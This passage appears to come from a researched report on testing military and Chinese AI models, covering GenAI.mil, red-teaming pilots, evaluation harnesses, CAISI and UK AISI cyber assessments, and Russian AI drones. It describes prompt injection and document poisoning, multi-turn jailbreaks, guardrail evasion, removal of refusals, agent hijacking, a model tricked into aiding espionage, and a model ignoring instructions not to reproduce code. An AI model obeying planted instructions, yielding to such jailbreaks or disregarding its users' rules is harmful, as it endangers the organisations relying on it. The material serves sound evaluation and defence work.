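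Michael later said that 80,000 personnel were using commercial AI tools in December 2025 and 1.5 million in June 2026. The second figure is about 43% of the workforce, according to *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the 1.5 million were "daily users". The Pentagon added versions of Grok and ChatGPT around the start of September, according to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Later that month, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave the latest count.

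With so many users, rare failures happen every day. If 2 million people each ask five questions a week, and one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error, the platform produces 1,000 serious errors a week.

### Failures with and without an enemy

A language model can invent facts even when no enemy interferes, because it produces plausible text whether or not it has the information. It can also refuse a legitimate request, such as an army doctor's question about nerve-agent poisoning, because its developers trained it to avoid the subject of chemical weapons. Its answers can vary with the wording of a question or the ethnicity of a patient.

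An enemy can attack a language model through the material it reads. GenAI.mil uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents or web pages and adds relevant passages to the user's question. An enemy who gets a page into that collection can plant false information (document poisoning) or a hidden instruction (indirect prompt injection). The instruction might tell the model to leave one unit out of every summary, or to copy sensitive text somewhere an outsider can read it. Leaks also happen without an enemy, for example when an employee pastes a secret report into an unclassified tool.

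Suppose a logistics officer asks a model for a bridge's load limit, and it answers 60 tonnes when the true limit is 40. The model may have made up the figure because no document gave one. The enemy may also have published a page with the wrong figure, or hidden a sentence in a correct page telling the model to add 20 tonnes. The officer sees the same wrong number in each case. To find the cause, investigators need a record of every passage the model read, and even then they may be unable to tell a planted figure from an honest mistake.

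Testers can separate reliability failures from the effects of prompt injection by asking a model the same question many times with clean documents and many times with a planted sentence added. Errors with clean documents are reliability failures, and any increase in the error rate when the sentence is added is the effect of the injection.

Making a model more reliable can expose it to attack, and protecting it from attack can make it less reliable. The War Department claimed that checking answers against Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk of invented facts, though it gave no figure. But the search also brings in text from the open web, where an enemy can publish. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports concerns rather than measured failures. Some service members feared cached search results could corrupt the platform's data, and others worried about leaks and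 prompt security. A filter against prompt injection could block legitimate work if it rejected any document containing instructions, because military orders consist largely of instructions.

Having several models helps less than it seems to, because they can fail together, as the Patriot computer and crew did when both relied on the Tornado's IFF. Lopez writes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get a first, second and third opinion. If all three models read the same poisoned page about the bridge, all three may answer 60 tonnes.

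Outsiders cannot log on to GenAI.mil, but they can rehearse an attack on the commercial versions of Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. The attack may still fail on the military versions, which can have different instructions and filters. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that the platform also hosts more than 100,000 custom AI agents. A sentence planted in text that an agent reads can affect its actions as well as its answers.

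### The military medicine pilot

About a year before GenAI.mil opened, CDAO tested language models on two medical tasks, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot. Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, ran the exercise with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages military health records. OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, a repost of the Pentagon's January 2025 release, states that more than 200 people took part, compared three popular models and produced over 800 findings. The Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) gives the same numbers and dates the exercise to autumn 2024. Both accounts come from the Pentagon, so neither independently confirms the other.

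The participants were volunteer clinicians and healthcare analysts. A Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’* (2025) that the participants acted out realistic situations, such as summarising a patient's record or asking for clinical advice, and used fictional cases to protect real patients. The organisers hid the models' names to prevent bias. CDAO had offered a financial bounty in an earlier crowdsourced exercise in spring 2024.

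CDAO called this red-teaming, but much of it resembled a reliability test. Doctors using a chatbot in their normal work are likely to notice a wrong dose, but their use doesn't test the chatbot against an enemy who has spent months developing prompt injection attacks. The only type of problem the spokesperson named was bias, including demographic bias.

The release describes the findings as "potential" vulnerabilities and biases and gives no rule for counting them. Eight hundred findings could be 800 different faults or 50 faults that 16 people each reported. The release also omits the number of attempts. If each of 200 participants held 10 conversations, 800 findings would mean two for every five conversations, but if each held 100, it would mean one for every 25. The release doesn't break the findings down by model either, so a hospital cannot tell which of the three did best.

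A high count also doesn't show how much the participants missed. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), a paper on public red-teaming, argues that the field lacks a coherent theory but mainly aims for coverage, a comprehensive view of the harm a system could do. Testers could estimate coverage with a method that biologists use to count animals. They divide the participants into two groups that work separately, remove duplicates, and see how many faults both groups found. If one group finds n₁ faults, the other finds n₂, and m are the same, the estimated total is

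N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

Suppose the first group finds 60 faults and the second finds 50, including 30 that the first group also found. The second group has found half of the first group's faults, so it has probably found about half of all faults, which puts the total at about 100. Together the groups have found 80, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. The true number is usually higher, because both groups tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

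To measure bias, testers can give a model two versions of a fictional case that differ only in the patient's ethnicity. Because a language model may give different answers to identical questions, testers also have to repeat each case unchanged. If the advice differs in 12 of 100 pairs when the ethnicity changes and in 10 of 100 when nothing changes, chance explains most of the 12 differences.

### What followed the pilot

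The Pentagon promised to turn the results into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools. Testers could then try every new model on the cases that caused trouble, but comparisons with the three original models would be unfair, because the cases would be in the benchmark only because those models had failed on them. A new model that is no better overall but fails on different cases could easily score higher. Testers can reduce this problem by adding cases that weren't chosen for their difficulty.

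CDAO was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run such exercises, but the playbook does not appear to be public. CDAO had already launched a generative AI version of its Responsible AI Toolkit in December 2024, which it announced in *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024).

Military hospitals have since adopted a related tool. The Defense Health Agency's *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026) describes software that records a medical appointment and drafts the clinical note. The agency offered it to about 400 providers at four sites between 31 October and 11 December 2025, then introduced it in military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026. Clinicians reported spending much less time on notes. The agency's account contains no error rate for the drafts and doesn't mention the red-teaming pilot, so it's unclear whether the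 800 findings influenced the tool.

A clinician still has to review and sign each note. Testers could measure how well this safeguard works by planting errors in draft notes from fictional appointments, as in the proposed test of Patriot crews.

### Mystic Depot

An exercise with 200 volunteers takes too long to repeat for every new model, particularly as the Pentagon now wants to field new models within 30 days of their release. In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for an "evaluation harness", software that gives different models the same tasks, records what they do and scores the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026) reported that the programme was called Mystic Depot and that vendors had less than two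 weeks, until 24 March, to respond. A finished harness could differ from the published requirements.

The harness has to accept any model from any developer through a standard connection. The journalist Michael Peck quotes a requirement that it give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors". This requirement is hard to meet because instructions written with one model in mind may suit that model best. The harness also has to work in classified clouds and on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks, so that testers can evaluate the version of a model that people will use there, with its actual filters and documents.

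Companies also had to propose a method for writing benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. They would identify what a mission requires, divide it into measurable tasks and define how to score each one. For the bridge, the tasks might be to find the right document, extract the load limit and report when no document gives one. A single overall score would hide the failure of a model that does well on the first two tasks but always invents an answer on the third.

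According to ExecutiveGov, the benchmarks should use open models, which anyone can download, to establish baselines. A vendor may change or withdraw a commercial model at any time, but an open model can stay the same for years, so testers can rerun it to check whether a benchmark has become easier.

They must also resist gaming, meaning that vendors should not be able to raise their scores without improving their models. A vendor can do this without seeing a single question. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and a vendor submits 20 versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 80%. The standard error of each score is

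√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 percentage points.

If the versions make independent errors, the best of the 20 will on average score nearly 84% by luck. The government can retest the winner on new questions, limit the number of submissions, or do both.

*SALUTE* (2026), a South Korean project that tests and adapts language models for defence tasks, received 96% of its funding from the defence company Hanwha Systems. Its results may still be correct, but a buyer would want independent confirmation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* similarly urges CDAO to go beyond vendor-led pilots and standardise safety thresholds for procurement.

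### People, models and bad connections

Mystic Depot is meant to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Let e_H be the share of summaries with a serious error when officers write them alone, e_A the share when the model does, and k the share of the model's errors that officers catch when they check its work. If the officers add no errors of their own, the combined error rate is e_A × (1 − k), which has the same form as the Patriot formula. The combination is more accurate than the officers alone only if

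k > 1 − e_H / e_A.

If officers working alone had a hypothetical error rate of 8% and the model had one of 12%, officers reviewing the model's output would have to catch more than a third of its errors to do better than they would alone. If automation bias led them to catch only a quarter, the combined error rate would be 9%, which is worse than without the model. The model may still be worth using if it saves enough time.

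Public claims for GenAI tools have mostly been about saving time. Rogelberg reports that Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200. Another official said his team considered a report written with GenAI.mil their best in five years. Neither claim includes an error count, and Rogelberg considers the quality of the work an open question. A fair trial would assign similar reports to teams with and without the model, hide from reviewers which team wrote each report, and include the time spent checking.

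The harness must also simulate poor or missing network connections. A lost connection might stop the model from answering, which the user would notice. It is worse if the document search fails while the model keeps working, because the model then answers the bridge question from memory in the same confident tone. Testers can detect this failure by running the same tasks with delays, dropped connections and missing documents, and counting wrong answers separately from missing ones. An enemy can cause these conditions by jamming, so the results are useful for both reliability and security.

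The solicitation also asks for automated red-teaming, in which software sends hostile prompts and attack patterns to a model. The software can try thousands of attacks on each new version, which no group of volunteers could do. Research on civilian models points to two weaknesses that would affect any such system.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The simplest automated red-teaming tools send a model a stored list of attacks. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) notes that garak, a widely known scanner for language models, relies heavily on such lists. Developers can train a model to refuse everything on the list, and it will then pass the test even if a slightly different attack would work.

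Srivastava and colleagues describe ASTRAL, a method that generates new test prompts automatically and exposed substantially more unsafe behaviour than fixed sets of prompts did. They also cite research on guardrails, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs. In that research, attackers who inserted invisible characters or swapped letters for lookalikes got past some widely used guardrails up to 100% of the time. A filter trained to detect a hostile sentence may miss it after such a change, although the model can still process it.

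AVISE tests the Red Queen attack, which takes place over several messages. A user claims to be worried that somebody else is planning harm and asks for help to prevent it. This draws out information that the model would refuse to give if asked directly. The original researchers built 560 versions of the attack. Lempinen and colleagues chose 25, added a second language model to help with the attack, and tried it on nine recently released models. All nine were vulnerable to some degree.

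These experiments used general-purpose models, so they don't give a failure rate for GenAI.mil. The AVISE attack is also a jailbreak, in which the user gets a model to break its rules. On a military network, the user is normally an employee, and an outside enemy is more likely to plant text in a document. A model could resist all 25 attacks and still follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's invoice.

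An attacker without a clever method can still succeed by trying many times. By the rule of three, testers who see no successful attacks in 300 trials can claim that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. But if the true rate is just below 1%, an attacker who tries 300 independent wordings has almost a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Because language models' outputs vary from run to run, AVISE lets testers choose how many times to repeat each attack, though more repetitions need more computing power.

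### Errors by automated judges

Somebody also has to decide whether each attack worked. With thousands of responses to read, automated red teams often leave this to another language model. The judge in AVISE was right 92% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.91. F1 combines precision and recall, and for 100 responses with 8 errors it equals

2 × TP / (2 × TP + 8),

where TP is the number of successful attacks that the judge recognised. A score of 0.91 means that TP was about 40. The judge missed at most 8 more, so between about 40% and 48% of the responses were successful attacks. The two scores don't show how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were misses.

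A judge that works well on this mix can be badly misleading about a safer system. Let p be the true share of attacks that succeed, s the share of successes that the judge recognises, and r the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The measured success rate is

q = s × p + r × (1 − p).

Suppose s is 92% and r is 8%. If half of all attacks succeed, q is 50%, because the errors cancel out. If only 1% succeed, q is 8.8%, almost nine times too high. Testers who know s and r can correct the result with

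p = (q − r) / (s − r),

but both rates may change with the model, the language or the type of attack. The judge also reads text that the attacker helped to produce, so a good attack might fool both the model and the judge.

Srivastava and colleagues recommend calculating precision, recall and similar measures for the red-teaming exercise itself, which requires people to check some of the judge's decisions. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) used AI agents to red-team medical models, and had physicians review responses and help interpret the medically relevant failures.

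Reviewers can remove the judge's false alarms by reading the responses it flags, but the attacks it misses are as hard to find as the targets that image software misses. If 1% of 10,000 attempts succeeded, the judge in the example would miss 8 of the 100 successful attacks, and reviewers would have to search 9,116 unflagged responses to find them.

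## Government tests of Chinese AI models

The Pentagon looks for faults in its own language models so they can be fixed. Similar faults in an opponent's model may benefit the government testing it. For example, if a Chinese hacking agent fails partway through an intrusion into an American network, the network's owners benefit.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have both published tests of Chinese language models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) release leading models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up a model, run it on their own computers and alter it. The testers therefore have unusually good access, whereas an army usually has to capture an enemy's drone to study it.

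### Two questions about a foreign model

A government may ask whether its own staff and companies can safely use a Chinese model, and how much harm an opponent could do with it. CAISI's reports cover both questions. A weakness that puts American users at risk can also be used against an opponent. For example, an AI agent may follow instructions planted in an email, an attack known as prompt injection, which CAISI calls agent hijacking. An American office using such an agent could lose its files. If a Chinese intelligence unit used the same agent to sort stolen documents, American defenders could plant instructions for it to find.

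| Test | Is the model safe for us to use? | How dangerous is it in an opponent's hands? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Shows whether the model is useful | Main evidence |
| Agent hijacking | Main evidence | A weakness that defenders might exploit |
| Compliance with malicious requests | Matters if staff or customers might misuse it | Matters for attackers who use the model as released |
| Political slant | Matters to anyone who relies on its answers | Matters for propaganda, not for hacking |
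| Cost | Affects the budget | Affects how many attacks an opponent can afford |

Compliance tests reveal little about what a capable state could do with a model, because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals. Abliteration, one such method, edits the weights to weaken refusals and leaves most other abilities intact. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from Z.ai's newest model at a few thousand dollars.

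### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluations of Chinese models. CAISI published its first large evaluation that September and labelled the models "adversary AI", according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025). CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE Project's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*.

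The American models did better overall. When working as an agent, DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than the leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of malicious requests and the American models with 8%. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave four times as many inaccurate and misleading answers as the American models.

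The two ratios are hard to interpret without absolute rates. If attackers hijack American agents 1% of the time, a factor of 12 means 12%, which many offices could manage with human checks. If the American rate is 5%, the same factor means 60%, and no office should let the agent read outside email. The 94% figure mainly describes what an unskilled user could get out of the model, since a state would not need the jailbreak.

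Political slant also depends on the language of the question. In December 2025 CAISI reported that answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A test in English alone would have missed most of the effect, which matters to an analyst who asks questions in Chinese about Chinese sources. These scores are not comparable with those from September because CAISI had since enlarged its set of questions.

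### GLM-5.2: hard to hijack, willing to hack

In its fullest recent report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, but less capable than the best American models. The size of the gap depends heavily on the task.

| Benchmark (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
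| ExploitBench: attack flaws in Chrome's V8 engine | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: solve hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench: rewrite programs in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SMT 2025: school mathematics contest | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

All four models score above 90% on the science and mathematics questions, so these benchmarks barely distinguish them. They differ widely on long tasks such as building an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. ExploitBench gives the model a flawed version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and the patch that repairs it. The model must build the most powerful attack it can. The score counts partial progress, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

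To test for hijacking, CAISI put each model in a simulated office and hid attacks in the emails, calendar entries and documents. It tried 31 publicly known attacks on separate practice cases, then used the most effective one for each model and situation in the real test. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used software that kept generating new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. This adaptive test covered only one malicious task and one way of planting the text.

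The result refutes the claim that all Chinese models are easy to hijack. It does not show that Chinese models in general have become safer, because it comes from a different company, model and set of attacks than the 2025 figure. The result is mixed for American defenders, since a GLM-5.2 agent run by an opponent would also be harder to sabotage.

In CAISI's safeguard tests, whether GLM-5.2 refused a request depended heavily on how it was worded. The model refused most of 30 cyber requests that stated a malicious purpose, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It refused none of 10 exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious framing. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because the tests used only prompting.

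CAISI ran the American models in two configurations. For the capability tests, it switched off their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block hacking requests, to measure the most the models could do. For the hijacking and misuse tests, it left those safeguards on, as they are for ordinary customers. Each configuration suits its tests, but only a few organisations can use the American models in the form that produced the capability scores. An ordinary criminal would get less out of the versions with safeguards, so an open-weight model may be more useful to that person than its place in the table suggests.

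CAISI ran the Chinese models' weights on its own servers. It did not test Z.ai's or DeepSeek's online services, and warned that these might give different results. Its findings therefore don't cover the risk of an employee typing sensitive text into a Chinese company's website. The report also doesn't include a test for the kind of backdoor that poisoned training data can create. The House committee warned that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect.

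### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger models followed within about two months. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 did not run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 flaws, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

The two institutes also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of its 10 attempts.

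As with hostile prompts, an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once 88% of the time. The 10% figure is very uncertain, since one success in 10 attempts is compatible with any true rate from about 0.3% to 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, whereas on a real network the first failed attempts might alert someone.

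Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In its newest assessment, dated 17 September, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

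Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, also tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2%), against 56 of 410 (13.7%) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). If all the attempts were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.6 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The true margin is probably wider, because 410 attempts at 41 flaws suggests ten tries at each, and tries at the same flaw are probably not independent. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3, and that gap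 fits CAISI's estimate.

Irregular, a security research firm, found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after testers had told it not to. A user could not rely on such a model to follow rules. Recall can also inflate a model's capability score, and so overstate the threat it poses, because the model would have no stored solution to repeat when an opponent used it to attack new software.

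### How many months behind?

The lag in months has become the figure that politicians quote. To calculate it, CAISI treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, a method that psychologists call item response theory. Each model i has an ability θ_i and each task j a difficulty δ_j. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − δ_j)).

CAISI then rescales the abilities so that 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points and GPT-5.5 1,260. The odds ratio between them is

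10^(460/400) ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's V4 Pro solves half the time. The formula describes each model's ability with a single number, but the gap between the two models varies by test. Both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, while GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2.

The lag is the time since American models reached about the same level. CAISI found V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

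UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, covers only hacking. UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It tested the models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks including The Last Ones.

| Model | Tester and subject | Comparable American model | Lag |
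|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

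On The Last Ones, V4 Pro's lag was more than seven months, which is outside UK AISI's range. V4 Pro did worse there than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best model of its time. UK AISI treats the networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than short tasks.

UK AISI warned that its tests cover only cyber capabilities and do not support inferences about other capabilities. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, infers from scores on a software-engineering benchmark that Chinese models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning. They may well be able to, but a test of repairing code does not establish it. Establishing it would require planning tasks, with officers judging the plans.

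A lag measured in months also doesn't show how far apart the models are in ability. A six-month lag is a gap of 300 points if American models gain 50 points a month, and 600 points if they gain 100. The lag is most useful to network defenders, who can treat it as the time they have to fix their systems before attackers can download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. This assumes that the lag will stay the same, and UK AISI cautioned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

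Later estimates differ again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the gap between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 is six to seven months. The article suggests that tighter chip controls could widen the general gap to nine months.

A lower price can help an opponent make up for a weaker model by running it more times. UK AISI put the cost of one long run against a simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore run V4 Pro about 71 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs help only if each has some chance of success, which isn't the case if the model always stalls at the same step.

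### What opponents have done with AI

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. The attackers had tricked the model into treating the work as legitimate security testing. Chinese hackers are therefore not limited by the lag of Chinese models, since they may use American ones.

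An American company can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts, as UK AISI points out, whereas nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have copied it. A spy may therefore accept a weaker model in exchange for privacy. Anthropic was able to discover the 2025 campaign because the attackers used its service. A group that runs DeepSeek on its own computers leaves no trace with the developer, so publicly known cases probably over-represent American models.

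In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several large banks and other financial institutions in South Korea. The House committee, relying on public reports, states that the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. The tool's Chinese origin does not establish who the attacker was, and the attacker may have had no link to any state.

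On 8 September 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-defence agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models on a large scale, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The method, distillation, trains one model on another's answers. It is a form of the extraction attack in NIST's taxonomy. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on it.

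Open models also help defenders. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* mentions that they helped Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, defend itself during an attack.

### Objections to the tests

Critics dispute CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro is eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own figures put the gap at about two months. CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing any results, and that DeepSeek's report left out those on which V4 Pro did badly. Committing in advance would prevent CAISI from picking benchmarks by their results, but the original selection may still have been unfair. Outsiders cannot check PortBench because CAISI keeps it private, although this also makes it harder to game.

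CAISI took some care to test the Chinese models fairly. It used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced some of their published scores to rule out its own mistakes. For GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai, and the scores would have been 5 to 10% lower without it.

The comparison for Kimi K3 is harder to defend. The American models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, but Shen (2026) points out in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the institutes did not name them. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had published a score of 57.2% for Mythos Preview, the highest in its table. Readers cannot tell whether the higher average reflects newer models, unreleased ones or a change in the test.

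Another objection is that governments can download only the models Chinese companies publish, not a version that the Chinese army may have trained on its own data. UK AISI adds that its setup probably slightly underestimates even the public models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. The results are therefore a minimum for what an opponent could do. They are a better guide for users, who would run the public version.

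Chinese developers seldom publish safety results of their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 releases by nine Chinese companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), though the companies may have tested others privately. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that Z.ai took down its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and now promises to publish through state databases.

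CAISI also evaluates a rival country's industry for a department that promotes American business. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda and notes that an independent index shows a steady gap, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. The two use different scales, which may account for part of the difference. The Chinese editors who introduced the CNAS report on 虎嗅网 dismissed such talk of threats as lobbying for measures to hold China back.

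The suspicion is reasonable, but not all the findings serve American interests. CAISI reported that V4 Pro cost less than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking well. UK AISI independently found the same four-month lag for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks. Japan's AI safety institute has since found that GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ability to develop attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Britain and Japan are American allies, so a test by a neutral country would carry more weight with Chinese readers.

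Better measurements may not settle the political argument about Chinese AI. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian observes that Americans keep describing China as about to win, even though evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind. She attributes this more to perceived threat than to measured gaps.

CNAS wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. CAISI needed 22 days for GLM-5.2. The joint report on Kimi K3 took seven days, and its estimate of overall cyber ability has a wide margin of error because it rests on ExploitBench alone. A three-day assessment would probably have to omit most of the tailored hijacking attacks, whose results matter most to an office that wants to use the model.

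## AI-guided drones in Ukraine and the testing of defences

Ukrainian analysts have to study Russian drones from their wreckage, whereas CAISI could download the Chinese language models it tested. Since 2025 the analysts have found small computers in the wreckage that can run image-recognition models. These computers could make jamming, one of Ukraine's cheapest defences, less effective. Jamming drowns out the radio signals a drone uses for steering or satellite navigation.

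Reports use "AI" for software that guides a drone without satellite navigation, follows a target that a human pilot has chosen, or chooses the target itself. *AI implementation and booby traps* reports that officers at a Ukrainian military briefing in June 2026 said Russia had introduced AI into its long-range Shahed drones. A month later Serhii Beskrestnov, a defence ministry adviser, said the full automation of Shaheds was "only a matter of time", according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). Both statements can be true if the officers meant navigation or target-following.

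### What analysts found in the V2U

The V2U is a small, winged Russian attack drone with a warhead of up to 3 kg. Ukraine's Defence Intelligence published a list of its parts in June 2025. The agency stated that the drone could search for and select targets by itself, according to *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025). Its computer was a Chinese Leetop A203 built around Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a commercial module that can run AI models without an outside connection. The drone had only one satellite-navigation receiver, which analysts took as a sign that its designers no longer relied on satellites. It also carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, and presumably navigated by comparing camera images with stored photographs of the terrain.

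These parts show only what the drone could do. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* cautions that autonomous attacks would depend on well-trained models. A person may have been choosing the targets through the modem.

*How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that V2U drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those from October and November had no means of outside communication. Nobody could have steered the later drones after launch, but their targets could still have been fixed in advance, so the missing modem doesn't prove that the software chose the targets.

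CSIS also describes an incident in May 2025 in which seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked together. It treats this as a group decision by the drones, but V2Us still carried modems that summer, so an operator may have redirected them. CSIS says it is inferring that the drones recognise each other by coloured markings on their wings.

### The Molniya and the Zaporizhzhia strike

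The Molniya is a much cheaper drone made of foam and plywood. In the ordinary version, a pilot picks a target by radio, and the onboard computer can finish the attack if the link fails. According to CSIS, this computer follows a moving object that stands out from its background, but it cannot tell a tank from a bus. A newer version has no control antenna, only a camera and a computer.

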